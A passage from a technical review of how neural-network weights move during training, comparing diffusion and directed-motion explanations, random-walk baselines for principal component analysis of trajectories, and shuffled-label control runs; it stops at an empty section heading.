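Kunin and colleagues started from trained networks, so their measurement excludes the initial descent. They fitted their power laws to the last two thirds of each ten-epoch run. For ResNet-18, the fitted exponent increased with trajectory length, but at a slowing rate. They suggest that the squared displacement may be a sum of power laws.

Diffusion plus steady directed motion is a sum of this kind. If the two contribute equally at the crossover time t×, the exponent at time t is

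1 + t/(t + t×)

The displacement exponent is 1.5 at the crossover and 1.9 at nine times the crossover. The exponent of a walk held near a minimum would instead fall towards 0 as the displacement levels off. The rising exponent therefore suggests that some directed motion continues after the loss has stopped improving. Kühn and Rosenow saw such motion directly in LeNet.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) continued training three small, already converged language models on their original data and fitted a power law to the distance the weights moved. The exponents were 0.33 for TinyStories-1M, 0.32 for TinyLlama-15M and 0.49 for TinyStories-33M. Diffusion exponents describe squared distance, so they are twice as large, at about 0.66, 0.64 and 0.98. The largest model, with 33 million weights, therefore moved almost like an ordinary random walk. These exponents may not hold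 for the far larger language models in current use.

For three vision models, the fitted exponents were 0.004 or less. A distance that grows as t^0.004 grows by less than 6% when the number of steps increases a millionfold. These networks had trained first with an adaptive optimizer and then with SGD at a low learning rate, so their weights probably moved early and then almost stopped.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material. In their theory, distance grows as a power of time with exponent d_s/(2λ). The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly the walk spreads through that volume. The theory predicts that d_s is at most λ. Their measurements agree, but they calculated d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ,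 so the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most 0.5. The agreement therefore confirms that the weights moved no faster than an ordinary random walk, but it is not independent evidence for the porous-material model. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a wide range of curvatures can produce similar exponents.

### Comparisons with glass

When a liquid cools into a glass, its particles become trapped among their neighbours, and their mean squared displacement levels off until they escape. Baity-Jesi and colleagues looked for the same plateau in the weights of neural networks, but did not find it in networks large enough to fit their data. When they cut the hidden layer of one network from 10,000 units to 10, the training loss on CIFAR-10 stayed above zero and a plateau appeared. They take this as a possible sign that the weights were trapped in poor minima.

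In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) ran a similar comparison with a noise-free control. They trained small fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, first with SGD and then with the full gradient plus artificial Gaussian noise. A temperature T sets the variance of that noise, and at T = 0 the method is plain gradient descent.

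In networks too small to fit their data, Kerr Winter and Janssen saw a short plateau at low temperatures. It also appeared at T = 0, so it cannot be caused by noise pushing the weights over a barrier. This casts doubt on the trapping explanation for the earlier plateau too, although the two experiments used different data and training methods. Below a threshold temperature, displacement in these small networks hardly depended on T, which means the average gradient was causing it.

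In networks large enough to fit their data, the weights instead moved like an ordinary random walk at every temperature above zero. At T = 0, the mean squared displacement per weight was only about 10⁻¹⁶ after 100,000 steps, so noise caused practically all the movement at higher temperatures.

That result depends on the loss function. Kerr Winter and Janssen used a squared hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example the network classifies by a sufficient margin. Once every example has reached that margin, every batch has zero gradient, so the average gradient and the gradient noise of ordinary SGD both vanish, but the artificial noise continues. The experiment therefore shows that the loss surface is flat in these places, but not that SGD would diffuse across it.

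### Why the laws disagree

The table converts the results to squared displacement, so an ordinary random walk has an exponent of 1.

| Study | Networks and data | Measured from | Period | Growth of squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffer and colleagues | ResNet44 on CIFAR-10 | Initialization | First phase, at a high learning rate | (log t)² |
| Baity-Jesi and colleagues | Four image classifiers | Various steps during training | Mostly until long after the data were fitted | Exponent near 1 over short intervals, late in training |
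| Chen and colleagues | ResNets, mainly on CIFAR-10 | Every step in a 1,000-step window | 500 epochs | Exponent above 1 early (at longer lags), 0.78 late |
| Kunin and colleagues | Five ImageNet classifiers | Finished network | 10 further epochs | Power law; exponent rises with run length (ResNet-18) |
| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Three small language models | Converged network | Continued training on the original data | Exponent 0.64 to 0.98 |
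| Kerr Winter and Janssen | Small networks on handwritten digits | A step after initial training with SGD | More than 200,000 steps | Exponent 1 in large networks with added noise |

The choice of reference point alone can change how measured displacement scales with time. Suppose a network is at distance 10 from its initialization and then diffuses a distance of 1 at right angles to its earlier path. Measured from the checkpoint where the diffusion began, the displacement grows from 0 to 1 as √t. Measured from initialization, it grows from 10 to only about 10.05, which looks almost flat on a plot.

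The time window matters because different laws look alike over a limited range. Between step 1,000 and step 100,000, t^0.11 grows by about the same factor as log t. The two curves differ by about 3% at step 10,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic axis, so a good logarithmic fit over this range does not rule out a slow power law. The window also determines which phase of training the measurement covers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw large networks slow with age while the loss was falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen saw no such slowing in large networks, but they started measuring after those networks had fitted their data.

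The learning rate determines how quickly a network passes through these phases. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, networks with learning rates below 0.05 did not reach the late phase within 500 epochs. Lowering the learning rate during training also flattens the displacement curve by itself, which may have happened in Hennick and De Baerdemacker's vision models.

A network that can fit all its data may reach a flat region of the loss, where little opposes the movement that noise causes in the weights. A network too small to fit all its data keeps a nonzero loss, and its average gradient continues to move or confine the weights. A penalty on large weights also confines them. Kerr Winter and Janssen trained networks with such a penalty, and displacement under SGD levelled off at about the value they expected from the penalty alone.

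### Logarithmic growth without noise

As logistic regression shows, logarithmic growth needs no noise. The simplest case has a single weight w and two examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. Under the logistic loss both have the same gradient, so there is no gradient noise even with one example per batch. Each step with learning rate η is

w ← w + η/(1 + e^w)

Starting from w = 0 with η = 1, the weight reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Every tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3. Hoffer and colleagues cite a proof by Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro that logistic regression on separable data follows the same law in general, up to a bounded remainder.

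In this example w is approximately log t + log η for large t, so a higher learning rate shifts the curve upwards without changing its slope. Hoffer and colleagues saw a similar constant upward shift after raising the learning rate for large batches and changing the normalization, which also made the slopes for different batch sizes more alike. They suspect that the shift came from limiting the size of the gradients in the first steps, but noise-free logarithmic growth would also shift the curves upwards.

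The noise-free explanation is also incomplete, because it does not explain why the slopes differed between batch sizes before the adjustment. In addition, the proof covers a linear classifier, whereas ResNet44 normalizes its activations, which makes its output insensitive to the overall size of most of its weight matrices. The curve's logarithmic shape is therefore compatible with both diffusion over barriers and directed motion.

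### Experiments that separate noise from directed motion

Varying the training settings is more informative if the two explanations predict different changes. The predictions below hold for plain SGD with independent batches. The middle column assumes a flat surface with only noise, and the last column assumes a steady average gradient with negligible noise.

| Change to the run | Displacement from noise | Displacement from the average gradient |
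|---|---|---|
| Batch size × 4, same number of steps | Halves | Stays the same |
| Learning rate × 2, same number of steps | Doubles | Doubles |
| Learning rate × 2, half as many steps | Grows by a factor of 1.4 | Stays the same |
| Different batch order, same start | Points in an unrelated direction | Stays the same |

Changing the batch size can separate the two explanations, unlike doubling the learning rate for a fixed number of steps. Kunin and colleagues tested 20 values each of the learning rate η, batch size B and momentum β on ResNet-18. They estimated the noise from one run and used it to predict the squared step length at the other settings, since this length should be proportional to η²/(B(1 − β²)). The measurements closely matched the predictions.

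This confirms that noise dominates individual steps, but not that it dominates the displacement. For displacement, Kunin and colleagues report only the fitted exponent, which moved one way and then the other as the batch size increased. Their theory does not explain this, because the batch size does not affect the damping ratio. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of batch size, because the exponent depends on the length of the run. Each run lasted two epochs, so the run with a batch size of 32 took 32 times as many steps as the run with 1,024.

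Chen and colleagues used windows with the same number of steps. The early exponent at longer lags changed by at most about 15% between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024. The distances the weights moved would be more useful than the exponent, because noise alone would carry the weights 2.8 times as far at a batch size of 128 as at 1,024, whereas a steady gradient would carry them equally far at both.

A full-batch run from the same starting point removes gradient noise. Kerr Winter and Janssen's runs at T = 0 did this for small networks. They also varied the batch size of SGD from 1 to the full 60,000 images in networks with a weight penalty, and the weights moved further with smaller batches. For the ImageNet networks of Kunin and colleagues, each full-batch step would process nearly 5,000 times as many images as an ordinary step, so matching the number of steps in their ten-epoch runs would take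 nearly 50,000 epochs.

Even when there is enough compute for a full-batch run, the run at best approximates the directed part of a noisy run. Without noise, the weights may follow a different path to a different minimum, and they lose the slow motion that noise causes along a valley of minima.

Twin runs avoid the cost of full batches. Two runs start from the same weights with the same settings but use different random batch orders. Let μ be the average displacement over all possible batch orders and V the mean squared deviation of a single run from it. For displacements Δ₁ and Δ₂ of the twins,

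E‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖² = 2V and E[Δ₁·Δ₂] = ‖μ‖²

The squared distance between the twins therefore measures the effect of batch order, and the inner product of their displacements measures the movement they share. In the earlier 10,000-step run, noise contributed a displacement of 8.8 and the average gradient contributed 100. Twins of that run would typically end up 12.5 apart, and the cosine between their displacements would be about 0.99. For a pure random walk in many dimensions, the cosine would be close to 0.

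The separation between twins can overstate diffusion. Early noise may send them towards different minima, after which their average gradients point in different directions and their separation includes different ways of learning the same task. Short twin runs from many checkpoints along one trajectory would reduce this problem, because the twins would have less time to diverge. The shared movement is not all learned structure, since it also includes weight decay and any systematic motion caused by noise.

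None of the measurements above compares twins this way. Networks that have finished training, like those of Kunin and colleagues, would be a good place to start. If diffusion causes their weights to keep moving, the squared distance between twins should stay about twice the squared displacement. If steady directed motion is the cause, the inner product should grow as t² and the twins should stay close together.

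## Principal components of a random walk

Displacement from initialization measures how far the weights have moved but not the shape of their path. Researchers study that shape by running a principal component analysis (PCA) on the saved weights, and one or two components usually account for most of the variance. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that two components accounted for over 90% of it when LeNet-5 was trained to classify handwritten digits. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), the first component accounted for 78.7% and the second for 16.4% in a small network trained to solve a differential equation. The paper concludes that a plot of these two components gives "a great deal of insight" into the optimizer's path.

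A low-dimensional trajectory is not evidence of learning, because noise can produce one too. In a long random walk through many dimensions, the first principal component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the first two account for 76%, even though every step points in a new random direction.

### Why the variance collects in a few components

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this result for neural networks. They built on *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* by Moore and Ahmed (2017), who had encountered the problem in data on influenza virus evolution.

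Take a walk of n steps in d dimensions, with d much larger than n and a mean squared step length of 1. Independent random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two positions simply counts the steps they share:

xₛ · xₜ ≈ min(s, t)

Neighbouring positions late in the walk share almost all their steps, which is why a few directions can describe most of the path.

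PCA first subtracts the mean position. Centring this n × n matrix of inner products gives a matrix with a simple pseudo-inverse, which has 2 on the diagonal, −1 beside it and 1 in the first and last corners. The eigenvectors of that pseudo-inverse are cosine waves along the walk, and its nonzero eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(πk/n). The variance along the k-th principal component is proportional to the reciprocal:

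λₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

The approximation holds when k is much smaller than n. The total is the sum of squared distances from the mean position:

n(n + 1)/2 − (n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 = (n² − 1)/6

Dividing the first result by the second gives the share of the k-th component in a long walk:

ρₖ = 6/(π²k²)

The first three principal components of a random walk account for 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8% of its variance. The first 12 account for 95%, and about the first 61 account for 99%, however long the walk is. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the predicted variances except in the very last components.

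Their intermediate formula can be misleading on its own because it divides by n(n + 1)/2, the total for a walk measured from its starting point. This would give the first component only 20% and make all the shares add up to a third. They then rescale the shares to add up to 1, which gives the correct result. Moore and Ahmed use the correct total, but their formula for walks of finite length is missing a factor of 3.

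Economists face the same problem with prices and other series that wander over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few components account for nearly all the variation in such data even when the series have no common cause, and that standard criteria for counting common factors then indicate factors that don't exist. In an example from *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), the first three components seem to account for 38% of the variance in 100 independent series of 100 observations each, half random walks and half white noise.

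The Marchenko–Pastur law is the usual random-matrix prediction for independent entries. It fails for the positions of random walks because successive positions are strongly correlated, as *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) points out. A displacement matrix therefore needs a random-walk baseline.

### Centring changes the baseline

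PCA software normally subtracts the mean position. Taking the singular values of the uncentered displacement matrix instead measures variance from the starting point, and noise alone then puts a higher share of that variance in the leading components.

*Generalized dynamic functional principal component analysis* (2024) gives the eigenvalues for an uncentred Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk. For a walk of duration 1, they are 4/(π²(2k − 1)²). The mean squared distance from the start is t at time t, so the total is the average of t from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The shares are therefore

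8/(π²(2k − 1)²)

Without centring, when positions are measured from the start of the walk, the first component holds 81% of the total sum of squares, the second 9% and the third 3%. The first component's share is larger than with centring because the mean position lies some distance from the start. The square of that distance accounts for two thirds of the uncentred total, and nearly all of it falls along the first component.

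In the differential-equation example, the first two components together held 95% of the variance, compared with a noise baseline of 76% with centring and 90% without. Xu found PC1 shares of 68–83% in grokking runs, where the network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Because Xu subtracts the means, the plain random-walk baseline for those shares is 61%. If an analyst neither centres the weights nor subtracts the initial ones, the first component mostly reflects the initial weights, and its share can approach 100%.

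### Smooth curves from pure noise

Since the eigenvectors are cosines, the walk's position along the k-th component at time t is

(√(2n)/(πk)) · cos(πkt/n)

Along the first component, the walk moves steadily from one end to the other. Along the second, it goes out and comes back. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped cubic. Both are Lissajous curves, which plot one cosine against another.

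A high-dimensional random walk plotted on its first two principal components forms a smooth arc, so a similar arc in a plot of a training run need not mean that the network headed one way and then turned. The first component also points roughly from the start of the walk to its end. The cosine between this component and the net displacement is 2√2/π, or about 0.90. A first component that points towards the trained network is therefore weak evidence that training followed a special direction.

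### Baselines for other kinds of walk

The table gives the expected shares for several processes in many dimensions, worked out in the same way. All are centred except the second.

| Process | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Plain random walk, not centred | 81% | 9% | 3% |
| Momentum of 0.984, 1,500 steps | 68% | 16% | 7% |
| Exponentially shrinking steps, until the walk stops | 69% | 13% | 5% |
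| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process on its plateau, 10,000 steps with a pull of 0.001 per step | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| Random walk plus steady directed motion, for twice the crossover time | 80% | 8% | 4% |

In the limit of a long run, momentum doesn't change each component's share of the variance, but in a shorter run it smooths the path and shifts variance towards the first components. Whether a run is long or short depends on the length of the analysed window relative to 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 63 steps for the value of β in the table.

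A pull towards a minimum flattens the spectrum. If each step removes a fraction α of the distance to the minimum, the variance of the k-th component is roughly proportional to

1/(α² + (1 − α)(πk/n)²)

The components up to about k = αn/π have similar variances, and the variances of later ones fall off as 1/k². (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print 2πk/n in this formula but πk/n in the formula for a plain walk; the version here agrees with the plain walk when α is zero.) A process that starts at the minimum has the spectrum of a plain walk until it nears its plateau.

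If curvature differs between directions, the flattest ones eventually dominate both the displacement and the PCA. In *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, Onatski and Wang (2024) study independent series with different strengths of pull and again find apparent factors that reflect only each series' strong correlation over time.

Shrinking steps raise the PC1 share because the walk moves mostly early and then stays near its endpoint. If the variance of the steps decays exponentially over many steps and the run lasts much longer than the decay, the components' shares are 4/j², where j runs through the zeros of the Bessel function J₀ (2.405, 5.520 and so on). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on synthetic data, and its steps shrank this way. They also simulated a random walk with the same decay rate, and its projected curves looked very similar to the model's.

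Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others hardly changes the average share of variance that each principal component explains, provided the noise covers many more directions than the walk has steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked this with noise from a random covariance matrix in 1,000 dimensions. Moore and Ahmed found that the PC1 share still averages close to 61% in walks with few dimensions, but varies much more from walk to walk.

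Steady directed motion goes almost entirely into the first component. Let r be the variance it adds divided by the variance of the random walk, which equals the run's length divided by twice the crossover time. The PC1 share is then at least

(0.6 + r)/(1 + r)

A run that lasts twice the crossover time has r = 1 and a PC1 share of 80%. In the earlier example, with 10,000 steps and a crossover after 78, the share is above 99%. Once directed motion dominates PC1, the second component holds 38% of the remaining variance and the third 19%, close to the 39% and 17% in a plain walk. Directed motion plus noise should therefore produce a high PC1 share followed by a spectrum like that of a random walk. This pattern does not show whether the directed motion came from the data or from weight decay.

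### A linear model and ResNet-50 compared with random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with two models. One was a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, which reached 29.1% accuracy on held-out images. The other was ResNet-50-v2, which has about 25 million weights. It was trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps with a momentum of 0.9842 and reached 71.5%. They left out batch normalization because they thought it could confound the analysis.

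The ResNet-50-v2 weights were saved at every step in three windows of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training. PCA on 25 million weights was infeasible, so the weights were first projected onto 30,000 random directions, which approximately preserves distances.

The linear model's path was more directed than a random walk at the start of training. By the middle, its spectrum had flattened except for the first component and looked more like that of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. This fits a model that has almost reached its minimum and is moving around it.

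ResNet-50-v2's trajectory looked like a random walk with strong directed motion. The variances of its principal components generally matched the prediction for a random walk, except that the first was too large, especially at the end of training. Its curves in the middle of training were almost identical to Lissajous curves, but the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take this as a sign that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods.

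The random walk used for comparison with the network had no momentum. With a coefficient of 0.9842, momentum alone would raise the expected PC1 share in a 1,500-step window from 61% to about 68%, so it could explain part of the network's excess over the random walk without any directed motion. However, momentum would not make the excess grow towards the end of training, because the coefficient was held constant.

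The network had learned to classify images, even though most of its spectrum looked like noise. We therefore can't infer that a network has stopped learning from a spectrum close to that of a random walk, or that it has learned from a low-dimensional path.

### A surrogate with the same step lengths

The formulas assume steps of equal or smoothly changing length. Real steps may vary more, and a few large ones can dominate the PCA. A surrogate can match the lengths exactly:

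1. Subtract each saved position from the next and record the length of each step.
2. Put the lengths in random order.
3. Draw an independent random direction for each step, with all directions equally likely.
4. Add the steps up again to obtain a new path.
5. Run the same PCA on it, with the same centring, and record the statistic.
6. Repeat many times and compare the measured value with the resulting distribution.

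*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) used this surrogate on trajectories of optimized input embeddings. The method searches for a single input vector that makes a language model reproduce a given text. It starts with one token, optimizes the vector until the model reproduces that token, then adds the next token and continues from the current vector. Each trajectory therefore has one point per token. The model's weights stay frozen, so the trajectory records only changes in the input vector.

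They counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance and averaged this count over about 50 book excerpts. The last column gives the expected count for a random walk with equal steps and the average number of points.

| Model | Average number of points | Measured components | Permuted-step surrogate | Equal-step walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 | about 28 |
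| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 | about 35 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 | about 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 | about 61 |

In the three smaller models, the trajectories needed slightly fewer components than the surrogate, so Tarasov and colleagues attribute much of their low dimensionality to the geometry of random walks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trajectories needed 1.6 times as many components as the surrogate.

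Matching the step lengths made a large difference. The smallest model needed 13 components, which would have looked like strong structure compared with the 28 needed for an equal-step random walk. The difference almost disappears when the model is compared with the step-matched surrogate, probably because the largest jumps were about seven times the median and a few of them accounted for much of the variance.

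The result also depends on the learning rate. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the measured count rose from 33 at the table's rate of 0.1 to 72 at 0.5 and 100 at 1.0, both above the roughly 60 components of an equal-step walk. Scaling all of a random walk's steps by the same factor does not change its count, so larger steps alone can't explain the increase. The difference between the smaller models and the largest one may therefore partly reflect how well a rate of 0.1 suited each model.

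Tarasov and colleagues interpret the extra dimensions at 8 billion parameters as organized movement between separate regions, although they treat the number of dimensions only as supporting evidence. A more direct sign of such movement is that large jumps followed other large jumps more often than in shuffled sequences. But a random walk with a pull towards a centre also needs more components than a free one, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't favour their explanation.

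These trajectories also contain no gradient noise, because every optimization step uses the loss on the whole current text. The vectors moved towards a target that changed with each new token, and a series of such directed movements can have nearly the same spectrum as diffusion. The surrogate's close match in the smaller models therefore does not mean that noise moved the vectors.

### What permuting the steps destroys

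The surrogate removes every correlation between successive steps, including the one that momentum creates. If ResNet-50-v2 had moved by noise alone in one of its 1,500-step windows, its PC1 share would have been about 68%, but the surrogates would have averaged about 61%. In 30,000 dimensions, the surrogates' shares would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, so the run would have exceeded its null model by more than 30 standard deviations without learning anything. Saving the weights at intervals much longer than 1/(1 − β) steps removes most of this effect.

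Permuting the lengths also breaks up the learning-rate schedule. A noise-only run whose steps shrink exponentially until it stops has an expected PC1 share of 69%. Permuting spreads its large steps evenly over the run, which brings the surrogate's share back down to about 61%. Keeping the lengths in their original order and randomizing only the directions avoids this problem.

Using random directions also replaces the real noise covariance with equal noise in every direction. If the real noise lies in 50 equally strong directions, the PC1 share of a noise-only run has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. For a surrogate with equal noise in a million weights, the standard deviation is about 0.04 points. A share of 66% would then be unremarkable for the real noise but more than 100 standard deviations above the surrogate's mean. The surrogate can also give the wrong number of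 components, because noise confined to 50 directions can never need more than 50.

A better noise-only baseline uses the network's own gradients. A researcher holds the weights at one checkpoint, computes the gradients of many random mini-batches, subtracts their mean, and feeds the remainders through the run's optimizer and learning-rate schedule. This preserves the effect of momentum and the differences in noise size across directions. It still assumes that the noise at that checkpoint is representative of the rest of the window.

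Moore and Ahmed propose a check that needs no simulated noise. They run PCA on the first half of a path and measure how much the second half varies along the same components, in stretches of 25 steps. In a random walk with equal noise in 100 dimensions, the first component no longer dominates, because the second half is no more likely to continue in that direction than in any other. In a walk where 14 directions had 100 times the variance of the other 86, the check recovered those 14. Steady directed motion would also persist into the second half, whether the loss or weight decay caused it.

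Onatski and Wang recommend comparing the analysis of positions with an analysis of the steps between them, which have a nearly flat spectrum in pure diffusion without momentum. In the example with a crossover after 78 steps, the steady gradient accounts for only about 1.3% of the steps' total variance. But with 10,000 steps and far more dimensions than steps, its component has about 129 times the variance of a typical noise component. This analysis requires keeping the mean step in the data, because it contains the directed motion.

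## Training on shuffled labels

The baselines so far replace training with a simulated walk, so they can miss effects that a real optimizer produces. A shuffled-label control is a real training run in which the researcher first randomly reassigns the labels among the training examples. The inputs, label frequencies, architecture and optimizer stay the same, but the labels no longer depend on the inputs.

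The labels have to move between individual examples. Renaming whole classes, so that every shirt becomes a "boot", leaves the relation between images and labels intact. Drawing each label afresh with equal odds removes the relation but also changes the label frequencies if some classes are more common than others. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, gives the network a regularity to learn even when the labels are random, because all copies of an image share its label. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, therefore trained without augmentation.

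### Three runs from one starting point

A network can memorize shuffled labels, so a single control run with fixed shuffled labels cannot separate memorization from the effects of noise and the optimizer. Separating them requires a second control run whose labels change too often to memorize. Both controls start from the same weights as the run on the true labels and process the examples in the same order.

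| Run | Labels | What the network can learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Correct | Label frequencies, individual examples and rules that generalize |
| Fixed shuffle | Shuffled once, before training | Label frequencies and individual examples |
| Fresh shuffle | Shuffled again before every epoch | Label frequencies |

For any statistic of the trajectory, the difference between true-label and fixed-shuffle runs roughly measures the effect of generalizable structure, and the difference between fixed-shuffle and fresh-shuffle runs roughly measures the effect of memorization. A network trained on true labels also memorizes some examples, but probably fewer than one trained on a fixed shuffle, because a general rule already covers most of them.

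In the first epoch, the fixed and fresh shuffles are the same experiment, since each network is trained on every example once with a random label. They can diverge only when examples repeat, so the two controls are identical for a language model trained for a single epoch.

The fresh-shuffle run also mixes directed motion with noise. Averaged over many shuffles, every input has the same mixture of labels, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the overall label frequencies for every input. If 90% of the examples belong to one of two classes, a network that starts by giving each class a probability of 50% can lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats this way. If the classes are equally common, the loss can barely fall, but the average gradient still pushes the network to ignore differences between inputs.

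### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each training image a random label that stayed fixed throughout training, and left the training settings unchanged. The table shows their results without weight decay or augmentation on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

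| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 95.2% | 0.1% | 59.8% |

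Test accuracy under random labels was at chance. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the fit was surprising because training error on random labels would have stayed high if training could reach only simple functions.

Networks do not always memorize random labels, however. With weight decay, the small AlexNet failed to converge on them, and Inception v3 reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% without weight decay. A fixed-shuffle control that uses the same weight decay as the main run may memorize only part of its data, so researchers need to report its accuracy on the shuffled labels.

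### Why memorizing can take the weights further

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured how far the weights moved from initialization in networks with four hidden layers, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. They compared runs stopped at the same fit to the training data. In one experiment on digits, they stopped training once the correct output exceeded every other output by at least 10 for 99% of the examples.

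Displacement stayed roughly constant or fell as the hidden layers became wider, apart from slight logarithmic growth at very large widths. This is hard to reconcile with equal noise in every weight, because quadrupling the width gives about 16 times as many weights between hidden layers, and equal noise would make their combined displacement four times as large in the same number of steps. With true labels, displacement grew as the number of training examples raised to a power between 0.25 and 0.4, so ten times as much data meant 1.8 to 2.5 times the displacement. It also grew with the share of random labels, especially in large training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that stronger memorization requires the weights to move farther.

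A linear model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how shuffling labels can make weights move farther from their start. Its two training inputs, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), are nearly alike. If both have the target +1, gradient descent ends at the weights (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the start. If the targets are +1 and −1, it ends at (0, 10), ten times as far, because the model has to amplify the small difference between the inputs. Shuffling creates many such pairs by giving similar inputs different labels.

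Memorizing conflicting targets moves the weights more slowly at first but farther in the end. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, the weights move 0.65 in ten steps if the targets agree and 0.10 if they conflict. After 1,000 steps, the distances are 1.0 and 6.3.

A larger displacement may mean less generalizable structure, but only when the runs are otherwise similar. Zhang and colleagues fitted the digits exactly with a linear method that finds the solution with the smallest weights. For a model that starts at zero, the length of the weight vector is the displacement from initialization. Preprocessing the images raised this length from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

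Noise may also have contributed to Nagarajan and Kolter's result. A network that needs more steps to reach the same fit has more time to diffuse, and their comparison does not separate the distance due to diffusion from the distance that memorization itself requires.

### Input structure that survives the shuffle

The inputs shape a network's weights even when the labels are random and carry no information about them. Maennel and colleagues proved this for the first layer of a network trained with SGD, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the initial weights have no preferred direction. Under these assumptions, any rotation that leaves the input covariance unchanged also leaves the training problem unchanged, so the distribution of trained weights must have the same symmetry. The principal directions of the inputs are therefore also principal directions of the first-layer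 weights. The proof does not depend on the architecture, the learning rate or the number of random classes.

The claim that the weights and inputs share principal directions is weak on its own, because untrained weights satisfy it too. They vary equally in all directions, so any direction counts as principal. Maennel and colleagues also plotted the standard deviation of the weights along each principal direction against that of the inputs. Untrained weights would give a flat line. After training, the curve rose and then fell, and on CIFAR-10 it had a similar shape for random and real labels. They suggest that real labels make little difference here because the small image patches that the first layer processes are nearly independent of the label.

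The structure that a network learns from random labels can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, on 20,000 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. They rescaled the weights to their initial size between the two stages, and the second stage still went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. In a smaller network, they set the initial filters of three layers from the covariance of each layer's inputs, without using any labels. Test accuracy was 40% after 100 steps of ordinary training, compared with 31% from the usual random start, and 56% compared with 53% after 1,000 steps.

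A feature that appears in both the true-label and fixed-shuffle runs is therefore not necessarily noise. It isn't necessarily memorization either, because the symmetry argument also applies to a fresh shuffle, whose labels are equally independent of the inputs. The argument does not apply to Adam, which rescales some directions differently from others.

Training on random labels can also hurt later learning. With a different initialization scale and number of random classes, VGG16 learned more slowly in the second stage, and many ReLU units in its later layers had become inactive. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If it outputs zero for every image, it receives no gradient and may never recover.

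### Spectra of weights trained on true and random labels

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, compared whole weight matrices W. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, and measure how evenly the shares are spread by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

One paper calls H the effective rank and divides it by the number of singular values, whereas other papers use e^H, which can be read as a number of directions. Training on random labels produced matrices of high effective rank, much higher than training on true labels did.

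*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether each layer's main output directions matched the next layer's main input directions. It used a fully connected network, a VGG image classifier and an LSTM, a network for sequences, all trained at a constant learning rate. Under true labels, the layers aligned in this way, even without weight decay. Under random labels, alignment appeared at first but vanished with more training, so a control that stops early could look as well aligned as the main run.

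This later text covers the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) supports a different finding by Yunis and colleagues, that weight decay favours low rank, but cautions that its results do not show that falling rank causes generalization.

Altaf's swapped-label control and Xu's memorizing runs both had concentrated updates, so high rank is not a general sign of memorization. These results are compatible with those of Yunis and colleagues because they concern changes in the weights, while Yunis and colleagues analysed the weights themselves.

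### All three runs on Fashion-MNIST

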